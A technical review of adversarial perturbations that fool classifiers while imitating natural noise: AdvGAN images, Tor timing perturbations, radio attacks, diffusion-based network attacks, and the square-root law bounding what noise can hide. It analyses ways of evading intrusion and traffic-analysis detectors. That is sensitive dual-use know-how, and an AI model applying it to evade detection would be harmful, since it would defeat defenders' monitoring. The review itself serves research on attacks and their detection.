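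Simulations leave out other complications. Software generates even the legitimate signals in RML2016.10a and applies a modelled channel to them. The experiments on that dataset add each perturbation to a signal sample by sample, so the two line up exactly. An attacker with a real transmitter would not know when the receiver starts its next block of 128 samples, and a perturbation that arrives a few samples late may be less effective. Bahramali and colleagues suggest experiments on actual wireless systems as future work, and Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues planned to extend their attack to transmission over the air.

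## Discriminator-trained perturbations of images and network traffic

Image researchers trained perturbations against a discriminator before radio researchers did. Xiao and colleagues published AdvGAN in 2018, when most attacks used how much the pixels changed as the measure of realism. They wanted perturbed images that people would accept as ordinary, and they expected such images to get past defences more often too.

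### What the discriminator added to AdvGAN

AdvGAN's generator and discriminator follow designs for image-to-image translation, such as turning a sketch into a photograph. The generator perturbs each image, and the discriminator compares the result with clean images of the same class.

Xiao and colleagues trained generators on MNIST digits with three versions of the objective to find out what each part contributed. In every version, the generator could change a pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

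| Training objective | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Error term plus the perturbation's length | 86.2% |
| Error term plus a penalty on length above a set limit | 91.1% |
| The same, plus the discriminator loss | 98.3% |

The first improvement makes sense because a penalty on length keeps pulling the perturbation towards zero even when it is already small, so on some images the perturbation is probably too weak to change the label. A penalty that starts only above a limit doesn't shrink perturbations that are already below it.

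The second improvement is odder, because hiding a perturbation usually conflicts with causing errors. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to realism. But Wiyatno and colleagues describe a common explanation in which adversarial perturbations work by pushing an input off the manifold of natural images, where the classifier has had no training. If so, a term that pulls images back towards natural ones should reduce errors.

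The discriminator may have helped for a more mundane reason, by keeping training going. Once an image has the chosen wrong label and its perturbation is below the size limit, the other two loss terms are zero and the generator learns nothing more from them on that image. The discriminator loss still provides a gradient, which may have helped the generator work on digits it had not seen in training. The experiment leaves both explanations open, because Xiao and colleagues did not try replacing the discriminator with another term that would keep training going.

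They also reported only one success rate for each objective, without the variation between training runs. More importantly, they did not measure how detectable the three generators' images were, so the comparison shows that the discriminator helped cause errors but not that it made the images harder to detect. The limit of 0.3 also allows large changes, and Grosse and colleagues' batch test easily detected a simpler attack with slightly smaller ones.

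AdvGAN can also attack a classifier whose weights are hidden, provided the attacker can query it. The attacker trains a substitute to imitate the classifier's outputs, then trains the generator against the substitute. When the substitute was trained only on clean images, the perturbations fooled the real classifiers between 10% and 87% of the time, depending on the model. Xiao and colleagues then retrained the substitute after each generator update, using the real classifier's outputs on the newly perturbed images. The success rate rose to between 78% and 94%.

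### Classifiers trained on perturbed images

AdvGAN did far worse against adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on perturbed images with their correct labels. Xiao and colleagues tested three versions of this defence on five networks. Their attack succeeded on 5.6% to 18.7% of the MNIST digits and on 13.9% to 29.5% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. It still succeeded more often than the two competing attacks in 14 of the 15 comparisons. This fits their expectation that realistic perturbations work better against defences, though only relative to other attacks.

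These rates are for an attacker who did not know about the defence and trained the generator against an undefended version of the same network. A generator trained against the defended network might do better. On a public challenge with a hardened MNIST classifier, AdvGAN reduced accuracy to 88.9%, the lowest accuracy among the four attacks that Xiao and colleagues list.

### The human study

Xiao and colleagues tested how realistic their perturbed images looked to people. They perturbed 100 larger photographs, with pixel changes limited to 0.01, so that Inception v3, a standard image classifier, gave each a randomly chosen wrong label. Fifty online workers saw pairs of images, one original and one perturbed, for two seconds each and chose the more realistic one. They picked the perturbed image in 49.4% of 500 choices, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

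Xiao and colleagues report a margin of ±1.96 percentage points for this result, but the usual 95% margin for 500 independent choices is about ±4.4 points. The reported margin may be a mistake, since 1.96 is the multiplier used to calculate a 95% margin.

A result near 50% does not by itself prove that people could not tell the images apart. As Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) explain in *SCOOTER*, a study that is too small will rarely find a difference even if one exists. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would consider negligible, then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. If AdvGAN's 500 choices were independent, they would pass such a test with a margin of five percentage points but fail with four, which is fairly good evidence that the workers could hardly tell the images apart.

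This result is weaker evidence that the discriminator helped. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.01 allows a change of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, which people might not notice whatever method produced it. The workers did not see images from a generator trained without the discriminator, so the result has no baseline.

Xiao and colleagues also tested their images only on people, not with a statistical detector. Roth and colleagues' noise test detected nearly all photographs with changes of about this size, so a detector can easily find changes that people can't see. Those photographs came from a different attack, however, and AdvGAN's might have been harder to detect.

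### Delays that resemble natural jitter

In network traffic, added delays have to look natural. Nasr and colleagues tested their perturbations mainly on two kinds of traffic analysis, website fingerprinting and flow correlation. In website fingerprinting, an observer sees only the connection between a user and the Tor network and tries to work out which site the user is visiting. In flow correlation, the observer sees traffic both entering and leaving Tor and tries to match the two ends. For flow correlation, they targeted DeepCorr, a neural network that the same three researchers had built in 2018. DeepCorr compares packet sizes and the gaps between packets.

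The generator turns random numbers into a list of changes to the gaps between packets, which a relay can apply to any connection. Before use, a scaling step limits the average and standard deviation of the changes. A relay can hold packets back but cannot send them before they arrive, so it can shorten a gap only if it has already delayed the earlier packet. Even changes that average zero therefore require the relay to delay some packets.

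Internet delays vary naturally, and engineers call this variation jitter. Nasr and colleagues assume, from earlier work, that it follows a Laplace distribution, with density

$$p(d)=\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|d-\mu|/b}$$

Here $d$ is the deviation in timing, $\mu$ is its average, and $b$ sets its spread, with a standard deviation of $b\sqrt2$. This distribution has a sharper peak than a normal distribution and produces extreme values more often. The discriminator compares the generator's lists with random draws from this distribution. Bahramali and colleagues later used Gaussian noise in a similar way.

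Perturbations are harder to hide in network timing than in radio. The sum of two independent Gaussian values is Gaussian, so a radio perturbation that imitates Gaussian noise leaves the total noise Gaussian. Adding independent Laplace jitter to natural Laplace jitter, however, produces a total that is no longer Laplace. If the two are equally strong, the total has a rounded peak instead of a sharp one and a standard deviation about 41% larger than that of the natural jitter. A detector that measured total jitter over enough packets could find both changes, even if the discriminator could not tell the added delays from Laplace noise.

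### How much the perturbed delays achieved

Nasr and colleagues report in their introduction that jitter with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds cut DeepCorr's true positive rate from 90% to 20%. Elsewhere in the paper, the same amount of jitter cut it from 96% to 40%, or from 79% to 21% at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The rates differ at least partly because accepting more false matches also yields more true ones. All three results appear to be for perturbations without the Laplace disguise.

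A comparison at 20 milliseconds, with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, says more about the disguise:

| Change to the timing | DeepCorr's true positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Random Laplace jitter | 78% |
| Trained perturbation with the Laplace disguise | 71% |
| Trained perturbation without it | 68% |

The disguise weakened the perturbation's effect on detection by only 3 percentage points. The disguised perturbation reduced detection by 17 points, but random jitter, which requires no training, reduced it by 10. The generator therefore contributed 7 points at this strength.

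In tests on Var-CNN, a website-fingerprinting network, disguising the delays weakened the attack more when the delays were small. Var-CNN was right 93% of the time before the attack.

| Standard deviation of the delays | Misclassified without the disguise | Misclassified with the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 37.7% | 22.7% |
| 10 ms | 68.1% | 38.7% |
| 20 ms | 96.6% | 91.5% |
| 30 ms | 94.3% | 90.4% |
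| 50 ms | 98.8% | 97.9% |

At a perturbation strength of 10 milliseconds, the disguise removed nearly half of the effect, but at 50 it removed almost none. This is expected, since a strong perturbation can be weakened somewhat and still work. The table has no row for random jitter, so it is unknown how much of the effect is due to training. For attacks that aim for one particular wrong website, the paper reports identical numbers with and without the disguise at every strength, which looks like a copying mistake.

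There is little evidence that the disguise worked. Nasr and colleagues did not run a detector on the perturbed traffic. They show a histogram of the generated delays at 30 milliseconds, which has roughly the intended shape, but a histogram ignores order, so the same delays sorted from shortest to longest would produce the same histogram.

Inserting extra packets also had a large effect, even without a discriminator. Adding 500 packets to a connection, which increased its data by 11%, made another fingerprinting network, Deep Fingerprinting, wrong 91.8% of the time. An observer who counted packets might notice the extra ones.

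### Perturbation as privacy protection

The "attacker" in these experiments may be someone most readers would side with, such as the operator of a Tor relay who protects users from an internet provider trying to identify them. The same perturbations could also help a criminal who routes traffic through several computers to avoid being traced, since investigators use traffic analysis too.

A relay doesn't need to defeat every match to protect its users, because true matches are rare among the pairs an observer compares. *InstantCoFFEA* (2026) notes that flow correlation becomes harder when few of the observed flows have a counterpart at the other end, and even when all of them do, most pairs do not match. An observer with 10,000 flows at each end has 100 million pairs to compare, of which 10,000 match. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, about 10,000 wrong pairs are also reported as matches.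 With DeepCorr's true positive rate of 79%, 44% of the reported matches would be correct. With the 21% true positive rate under perturbation, only 17% would be correct, provided that the false positive rate stays the same.

Protection has to work against a classifier that the relay has no access to, so Nasr and colleagues trained perturbations against a substitute, an image network adapted to traffic. With 20 milliseconds of jitter, DeepCorr made 47% as many errors as the substitute did. Results against DeepCorr may not carry over to its successor DeepCoFFEA, which *InstantCoFFEA* tries to speed up, because DeepCoFFEA compares short segments of each flow and combines the results by voting.

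The perturbation needs to be hidden mainly when few relays use it, because detecting it could then single out their users and let a censor block them. If every relay perturbed its traffic, detection would reveal little beyond the use of Tor.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) finds that adversarial perturbations can substantially reduce the observer's accuracy while adding relatively little traffic. It also notes weaknesses in many early versions, which needed the complete traffic in advance, full knowledge of the observer's classifier, or an observer who would not retrain. Current research assumes a better-prepared observer. *SCSM* (2026), for example, assumes an observer who knows the defence and has a limited number of labelled recordings made under it.

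*Lightening the Load* (2025) presents a defence that doesn't depend on the classifier. The defence sends traffic at regulated rates, so that visits to a group of websites look alike, and the paper proves an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier. A perturbation learned against one classifier offers no such guarantee if the observer trains a better network. In the defence's strongest setting, the accuracy of the attacks tested fell below 30%. Regulating traffic in this way adds delays and dummy packets.

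Radio researchers have also used perturbations for privacy. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, the intended receiver must decode the message without any information about the perturbation, which limits the perturbation more directly than any requirement to look natural. *Stealth Signals* (2025) hides the transmission itself. Its generator turns a message into a signal meant to pass for background noise and trains against several discriminators at once, each representing a different listener. A second term in the objective rewards correct decoding.

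### Diffusion models instead of a discriminator

Researchers still build on AdvGAN, and *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) does so to make the attack stronger, but many newer attacks use diffusion models. Researchers train a diffusion model by adding Gaussian noise to real data in many small steps and teaching a network to undo each step. The trained network can then turn noise into a new, realistic sample.

After a diffusion model's denoising step, an attacker changes the sample slightly to make the target classifier err, and the next denoising step pulls the sample back towards natural data. *ScoreAdv* (2025) does this with photographs, and mixes in a noisy copy of a reference image at each step. The diffusion model replaces the discriminator in keeping the result realistic. Because it is trained before the attack, the attacker does not have to balance two networks that learn at different speeds. Generation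 is slower, however, because each sample takes many steps, while AdvGAN's generator takes one.

Adversarial images do not always look realistic. *AdvAD* (2025) reports that attacks without a limit on pixel changes sometimes produce obviously unnatural textures, and proposes a diffusion-style method that keeps the perturbation small. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 participants rate images from six attacks, three based on colour changes and three on diffusion models, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passed if its images scored within 0.2 points of real photographs, and none did. The attacks targeted a classifier hardened against small changes, so they had to make larger changes than AdvGAN did. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, also consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks.

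*Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes using diffusion models both to perturb network traffic and to clean it before classification. The attack in *NetDiffuser*, by Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026), is the most informative about whether perturbations can escape detection, because they tested it on two detectors that had no part in its training. The attack targets a neural network that classifies connections as normal or malicious from summary features, such as packet lengths and average gaps between packets. Kumar and colleagues measure how strongly these features correlate, perturb only the comparatively independent ones, and alternate perturbation with denoising.

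One detector, MANDA, flags connections whose position among normal and malicious data disagrees with the classifier's label. The other, Artifact, combines the density of similar known examples with the classifier's uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues measure detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random perturbed input as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Compared with standard gradient attacks, NetDiffuser lowered the AUC by up to 0.267 for MANDA and up to 0.534 for Artifact.

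Since the AUC cannot exceed 1, a drop of 0.534 leaves at most 0.466, which is worse than guessing. Artifact therefore tended to rate perturbed connections as more ordinary than clean ones, possibly because denoising favours typical values while real traffic includes many unusual ones. If so, a defender could look for connections that look too typical.

The comparison leaves out generators trained with a discriminator, so it doesn't show that diffusion hides perturbations better than a GAN. Other recent work does little to settle this. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) uses a discriminator both to train the attack and to measure how well it is hidden. *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks* (2025), which attacks intrusion detection for drones, defines stealth by the Wasserstein distance, which measures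 how close two distributions are rather than how easily an attack can be detected.

NetDiffuser also has a problem that image attacks don't have, because it changes the summary features and not the packets. An attacker can't always set two features independently, even if they correlate weakly. The shortest packet, for instance, can never be longer than the average one. Kumar and colleagues also describe adding noise until the original connection has become pure Gaussian noise, which would erase most of what made it a particular attack. The resulting features may look like real traffic and fool the classifier, but an attacker would still need to find packets that produce them and do the intended damage.

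## How much perturbation power can be hidden in noise

A generator can learn to produce radio perturbations distributed like Gaussian noise, but even a perfectly Gaussian perturbation adds power. If the channel noise has power $\sigma^2$ and an independent perturbation has power $P$, a receiver that subtracts the legitimate signal is left with power $\sigma^2+P$. A receiver that knows $\sigma^2$ can detect the excess if it collects enough samples.

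Research on covert communication, which studies transmissions that an observer can't detect, has worked out how many samples detection takes. The central result comes from *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012), in which a sender tries to reach a partner without an observer noticing. For an adversarial perturbation, the attacker is the sender and the defending receiver is the observer. Goeckel and Towsley later worked on the radio attack that Bahramali and colleagues published in 2021.

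### The detection bound

Let $p_0$ be the probability density of the receiver's measurements without an attack, and $p_1$ the density with one. The total variation distance between them is

$$V=\tfrac12\int |p_0(u)-p_1(u)|\,du$$

This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of measurements. A detector's alarm corresponds to such a set. Its probability is the false positive rate $p_{\text{FA}}$ without an attack, and $1-p_{\text{miss}}$ with one, where $p_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of attacks that the detector misses. These probabilities can differ by at most $V$, so

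$$p_{\text{FA}}+p_{\text{miss}}\geq 1-V$$

The best possible test reaches this limit. If $V=0$, the two error rates sum to at least 1, so a receiver can do no better than flipping a coin.

The total variation distance is awkward to compute for many samples, so Bash and colleagues bound it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D=\int p_0(u)\,\ln\frac{p_0(u)}{p_1(u)}\,du$$

The logarithm measures how strongly a measurement favours "no attack" over "attack", and $D$ is its average when there is no attack. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Divergence adds up over independent samples, so $n$ samples have $n$ times the divergence of one. Pinsker's inequality states that $V$ is at most the square root of half the divergence, which gives

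$$p_{\text{FA}}+p_{\text{miss}}\geq 1-\sqrt{nD/2}$$

Here $D$ is the divergence of one sample. The bound applies to every detector, including neural networks, but it is vacuous once $nD$ exceeds 2.

### The energy test

Suppose the receiver knows both the transmitted symbols, for example because they are a pilot, and the noise level. After it subtracts the signal, each remaining value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, or $\sigma^2+P$ if there is a Gaussian perturbation. With $r=P/\sigma^2$, the divergence per sample is

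$$D=\tfrac12\left[\ln(1+r)-\frac{r}{1+r}\right]$$

If the perturbation adds 10% to the noise power, $D$ is about 0.0022 nats. Over 10 samples, the two error rates must sum to at least about 0.90. Over 256 samples, the size of one signal in RML2016.10a, the lower bound on that sum falls to 0.47.

An energy test averages the squares of the remaining values and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Without an attack, this average has mean $\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$, which is about 9% of the noise power for 256 samples. A 10% increase is therefore hard to tell from chance, while a doubling shifts the average by more than 11 standard deviations. No other test is better at detecting a Gaussian perturbation when the noise level is known.

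The table compares the bound with the energy test's error rates, calculated for the threshold that minimises their sum.

| Perturbation power relative to noise | Samples | Lower bound on the sum of error rates | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.90 | 40% | 52% |
| 10% | 256 | 0.47 | 28% | 31% |
| 10% | 2,560 | None | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 256 | None | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

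At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, these perturbations are 20 dB and 10 dB below the signal. The energy test detects the stronger one almost without error from a single signal, no matter how closely it resembles Gaussian noise. At a 1% false positive rate, the test detects the weaker one about 12% of the time from one signal and about 87% of the time from ten pooled signals.

A receiver that doesn't know the symbols has more difficulty detecting the perturbation, because at the same signal-to-noise ratio, the 10% perturbation raises the total power by less than 1%. If the signal itself resembles Gaussian noise, as OFDM signals roughly do, this receiver needs about a hundred times as many samples as one that knows the symbols.

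### The square-root law

When $r$ is small, the divergence per sample is approximately $r^2/4$, so halving the perturbation's power reduces the divergence to a quarter. Putting this into the bound gives

$$V\leq\frac r2\sqrt{\frac n2}$$

To keep the sum of the error rates at or above $1-\epsilon$, it is therefore enough for the attacker to choose

$$r\leq\frac{2\sqrt2\,\epsilon}{\sqrt n}$$

The permitted power per sample shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This table gives the limit for $\epsilon=0.1$, which keeps the sum at 0.9 or more:

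| Signals of 256 samples that the receiver pools | Permitted perturbation power relative to noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 0.018% |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, noise can hide less than a fifth of the power of a −20 dB perturbation, even in a single signal.

Bash and colleagues also proved the converse with the energy test. They set the threshold at $\sigma^2 + d/\sqrt n$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its mean, then keeps the false positive rate to at most $2\sigma^4/d^2$ for every $n$. If the perturbation's power shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, it eventually far exceeds the margin $d/\sqrt n$, and the miss rate approaches zero. The test needs no information about the shape of the transmission, so an attacker can't get around this limit by training a better generator.

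In covert communication, the square-root law limits a sender to a number of hidden bits proportional to $\sqrt n$. An adversarial attacker has no bits to send, but a perturbation that keeps getting weaker will eventually stop changing labels. For weak perturbations the law limits the average power, so the attacker can instead perturb only a few randomly chosen signals at a fixed strength. With 100 times as many signals, the attacker can then perturb only about 10 times as many of them. The same rule applies to tests on partly perturbed batches. But each perturbed signal must also pass a test on its own, which rules out perturbations as strong as the noise.

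In *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio*, Bali, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used a sparse scheme of this kind because digital transmitters can't produce arbitrarily weak signals. Their transmitter sends at a fixed strength in a few time slots, agreed secretly with the intended receiver, and stays silent in the rest. They call this the first experimental validation of the square-root law on radio frequencies. Shielded cables connected the radios, and an artificial source supplied the Gaussian noise, so the test does not show how well a receiver can know its noise level in the open air.

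The law also assumes that the observer does not know the transmitted waveform. In Bash and colleagues' setup, the sender and its partner share a secret list of codewords, and an attacker's generator can get similar protection from its random inputs. A fixed universal perturbation loses this protection once the receiver has learned it, because the receiver can then check how closely the remaining values match the known pattern. The divergence per sample rises to $r/2$, which for the 10% perturbation is 0.05 nats, about 23 times as much as before. If the receiver also knows the perturbation's phase, it can detect the perturbation from one 256-sample signal with both error rates below 1%.

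Steganography, the practice of hiding messages in files such as images, also has a square-root law. Bash and colleagues cite the result that a sender can safely change a number of symbols proportional to $\sqrt n$ in a file of $n$ symbols. Both laws arise because divergence grows with the square of a small change. A radio receiver may have a good model of its noise, but a defender inspecting photographs has no exact model of clean data to compare them with.

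### Receivers that are unsure of their noise level

An attacker could avoid the square-root law by making the received distribution identical to the one without an attack. ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, show that senders can do this on some channels but name the Gaussian noise channel as one where it is impossible. Adding an independent signal to Gaussian noise always increases the variance, so the attacker would have to replace some of the noise, as *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) points out. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, describe an accomplice who could make this possible by transmitting Gaussian noise all the time and turning it down whenever the sender transmits.

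A more common source of cover is the receiver's own uncertainty. Noise levels change with temperature and with other transmissions nearby, and calibration is imperfect. Suppose the receiver knows only that the noise is within 1 dB of its nominal power, which means between 0.79 and 1.26 times that power. If it wants no false alarms at any of these noise levels, it must set the threshold at 1.26. When the noise happens to be at its lowest, a perturbation with 46% of the nominal noise power can stay below the threshold. More generally, if the noise lies between $1/\rho$ and $\rho$ times its nominal power $\sigma_n^2$, the limit is

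$$P<\left(\rho-\frac1\rho\right)\sigma_n^2$$

Collecting more samples does not help, because it makes the estimate of total power more precise but does not show how much of that power is noise. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the same formula to detecting brain signals, where the limit is called the SNR wall.

The 46% figure exaggerates how much an attacker can hide, since the noise is rarely at its lowest. He, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, instead averaged the error rates over all possible noise levels, treating every level in the range as equally likely on the decibel scale. They assumed that the receiver has unlimited samples and chooses the best threshold. The limit then becomes

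$$P=\left(\rho^{2\epsilon-1}-\frac1\rho\right)\sigma_n^2$$

With an uncertainty of 1 dB either way and $\epsilon=0.1$, the attacker can hide a perturbation with 3.7% of the nominal noise power. That is only about twice the square-root bound for 256 samples. But the power that can be hidden doesn't shrink as the receiver collects more samples, so with a million samples it is more than a hundred times the bound.

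This uncertainty makes the 10% perturbation much harder to detect. He and colleagues' formula gives error rates that sum to 0.74 even with unlimited samples, whereas a receiver that knows its noise level gets the sum below 0.09 with ten signals. A perturbation as strong as the noise exceeds the 46% limit, so the receiver can detect it without error despite the uncertainty. To hide it even in the worst case for the receiver, the uncertainty would have to be about 2.1 dB either way.

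A receiver can also reduce its uncertainty about the noise by measuring it during quiet periods. Sobers and colleagues discuss earlier work in which the observer does this and the square-root law applies again. An attacker who transmits constantly leaves no quiet periods, and a receiver that calibrates during the attack may count the perturbation as ordinary noise. The receiver would then need an older measurement or one taken with the antenna disconnected, although disconnecting the antenna would exclude external noise.

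Past measurements help the observer little if the noise level keeps changing. Sobers and colleagues consider a jammer that changes its power at random from one time slot to the next without knowing when the sender will transmit. The sender's hidden power then need not shrink as the slots get longer, even if the observer uses the best possible detector and knows the statistics of both transmitters. Fading between the jammer and the observer can have the same effect. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (2017), a related work, explains that the key condition is a random noise level that stays constant throughout the transmission. If the level changed many times, the fluctuations would largely average out.

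Fading also makes it harder to subtract the legitimate signal. *Covert Communication in Fading Channels under Channel Uncertainty* (2017) studies a sender who uses an ordinary transmission as cover for a hidden one, while the observer is unsure of the channel. A receiver under adversarial attack has a similar problem. If its estimate of the channel's amplitude is off by 10%, subtracting a known pilot leaves 1% of the signal's power behind, the same power as a perturbation at −20 dB. The receiver can improve its estimate with more pilots as long as the channel doesn't change.

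Uncertainty about timing helps the attacker less. Suppose the attacker perturbs one signal of 256 samples, and the receiver has to check 100 signals to find it. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 1%, the receiver must cut the false positive rate per signal to about 0.01%. At that rate, it detects the 10% perturbation less than 1% of the time. But according to Bali and colleagues, uncertainty about time or frequency only multiplies the number of bits a sender can hide by a constant, so it still grows as $\sqrt n$. They also urge caution about the assumptions behind results that beat this square-root law, because an observer can detect such transmissions if the underlying channel is continuous in time.

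### What a discriminator cannot learn from one vector

The discriminator that Bahramali and colleagues used never learned to measure excess power, because it compared perturbations with Gaussian noise of matching strength. An attacker could fix this by training the discriminator on received values that include the channel noise. But it would still classify one short vector at a time, and a single vector contains little evidence of a small increase in power.

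Each message in the wireless autoencoder consists of 14 numbers. If a Gaussian perturbation adds 10% to the noise power, the best possible discriminator is right only about 55% of the time on one message, so the generator would receive only a weak penalty for the extra power. But a receiver that pooled 200 messages would be right about 96% of the time.

A discriminator that judges vectors separately also can't detect that a perturbation repeats, but a receiver can, by subtracting the pilot from each of many received vectors and averaging the results. If the repeated perturbation has 10% of the noise's power and always arrives with the same phase, averaging 100 vectors leaves it unchanged but reduces the noise power to a hundredth, so the perturbation then has ten times the noise's power.

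A generator can leave the same kind of trace if its outputs share a common component. In one experiment by Bahramali and colleagues, the receiver averaged the remainders from 10,000 pilots and subtracted that average from later signals. This weakened the attack, and they concluded that the generated perturbations were too similar.

The attacker could train the discriminator on batches of vectors so that it could detect both repetition and small increases in power. Under the square-root law, the generator would then have to use less power as the batches grew, and a receiver could still pool more signals than the training batches contained. *Stealth Signals*, the covert transmission method with several discriminators, illustrates the effect of pooling. Each discriminator classifies one time slot of received samples, noise included, and the method requires the divergence to stay below a small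 limit $\delta$. Over $k$ independent slots, the total divergence can reach $k\delta$. With $\delta=0.02$, a listener's error rates must sum to at least 0.9 for one slot, but after 100 slots the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

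## Why fooling the training discriminator does not mean fooling other detectors

Attack papers that measure stealth with a neural network usually use the discriminator that was trained alongside the generator. Fooling that discriminator does not show that the perturbations are undetectable, because a defender can train a new discriminator or use a detector that works on a different principle.

### Three claims and their evidence

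| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The generator fools the discriminator it trained with | That discriminator's true and false positive rates on new outputs after training |
| It fools a fresh discriminator | The error rates of new networks, trained from scratch on the frozen generator's outputs and tested on further outputs |
| It fools detectors of other kinds | The error rates of detectors that measure something else, such as the spectrum, the classifier's uncertainty or a whole batch |

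The F1 scores that Bahramali and colleagues report measure only the discriminator used in training, and they are not fairly comparable across stealth weights. With a weight of 0, the discriminator has no effect on the generator's training, so it can learn to detect the generator's perturbations. With a weight of 50 or 500, the generator keeps changing to evade whatever the discriminator has just learned. Some of the drop in F1 from 0.99 to 0.61 may come from a discriminator that had not yet adapted to the latest changes. Training a new discriminator on the finished generator's outputs would have settled this, and would have taken little compute because each perturbation has only 14 numbers.

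A newly trained discriminator can do far better than the one used in training. When Arjovsky and Bottou froze image generators and trained new discriminators against them, the discriminators sometimes reached 100% accuracy.

One likely reason is that the discriminator is a neural network whose gradient the generator can use during training. The generator can lower its loss by producing more natural outputs, but also by finding outputs that this particular network misjudges, as it does with the target classifier. Further training of the discriminator corrects these mistakes only after the generator has exploited them.

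*Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* leaves out even that correction. Its method trains a discriminator in advance on perturbations from ordinary attacks on time series. Training begins with strong perturbations, which the discriminator recognises nearly every time, and then reduces their strength by a fifth per round until accuracy is no longer above 90%. This takes three or four rounds for some models and datasets and seven or eight for others. The attack then freezes the discriminator and follows the gradient of

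$$L_{\text{target}}(x)-\alpha\log D(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is, in this case, the probability that $x$ is perturbed. The gradual training should make the discriminator better at recognising weak perturbations, but it never trains on perturbations designed to fool it. Its errors also serve as the paper's measure of concealment. An attack that can follow a frozen network's gradient would be expected to fool that network, so these errors say little about a discriminator that has trained on the finished attack.

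A discriminator may also be trained for a different task from the defender's detector. *EVAX* (2026) describes a detector for attacks on computer processors and uses a generator to produce extra training examples. Its discriminator classifies attack samples as real or generated, while the detector classifies a program's activity as suspicious or safe. *EVAX* warns that the discriminator performs poorly as a detector. The tasks also differ in radio when a discriminator compares isolated perturbations with noise, because a receiver gets the signal, noise and perturbation added together.

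### Differences that a small network cannot represent

Suppose a generator draws 14 values from a normal distribution and, if an odd number of them are negative, flips the sign of the last one. Any 13 of the values are still perfect Gaussian noise, but the number of negative values is now always even, while in real noise it is even half the time. A detector that counts negative values would need about 20 perturbations to rule out chance at odds of a million to one. A discriminator with one small hidden layer would be very unlikely to learn this rule, because the pattern appears only in all 14 values together.

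Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved a general result about this limitation. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all discriminators of one design with $w$ adjustable weights. Their neural net distance between natural samples $p$ and generated samples $q$ is

$$d_{\mathcal F}(p,q)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_p D-\mathbb E_q D\big|$$

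This is the largest difference in average output between the two kinds of sample that any discriminator in the set can produce. If the difference is at most $\varepsilon$, a discriminator that calls each sample natural with probability $D$ is right at most $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ of the time on equal numbers of both kinds. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 55%.

Now consider a generator with very little variety. It has a fixed list of $m$ natural samples and outputs one of them at random each time. The proof that small discriminators cannot recognise it goes roughly as follows:

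1. For one fixed discriminator, the average output over the list is probably close to the average over all natural samples. The probability that the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$.
2. The weights can take infinitely many values, but nearly equal weights give nearly equal outputs, so it is enough to check a finite grid of settings. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $w$, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent.
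3. The probability in step 1 shrinks exponentially with $m$. A list whose length is roughly proportional to $w/\varepsilon^2$, again with a logarithmic factor, therefore satisfies every discriminator on the grid at once, and so nearly satisfies every discriminator in $\mathcal F$.

In one example, the natural samples are Gaussian noise, which is also what most radio attackers imitate. A test that looks up each sample in the list is always right, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the noise and the list is $\log 2$, its maximum. The small discriminator is too small to tell the two apart, even with more training samples.

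The discriminator that Bahramali and colleagues used has 14 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output, or 801 weights. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, $w/\varepsilon^2$ is about 80,000. The theorem includes an unspecified constant and a logarithm, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a list of roughly that length could fool every discriminator of that design. The discriminator that Chen and colleagues used is smaller, with 417 weights.

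Arora and colleagues also showed why generators often fool their discriminators. A mixture of roughly $w\log(w/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ generators can fool every discriminator with $w$ weights, even if each generator produces almost the same sample every time. A single larger generator can imitate the mixture by using some of its random inputs to choose a component. A discriminator's accuracy can therefore be near 50% whether or not the generated distribution is close to the natural one. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the measured distance between the two distributions may be small because the discriminators are "too weak to see the difference."

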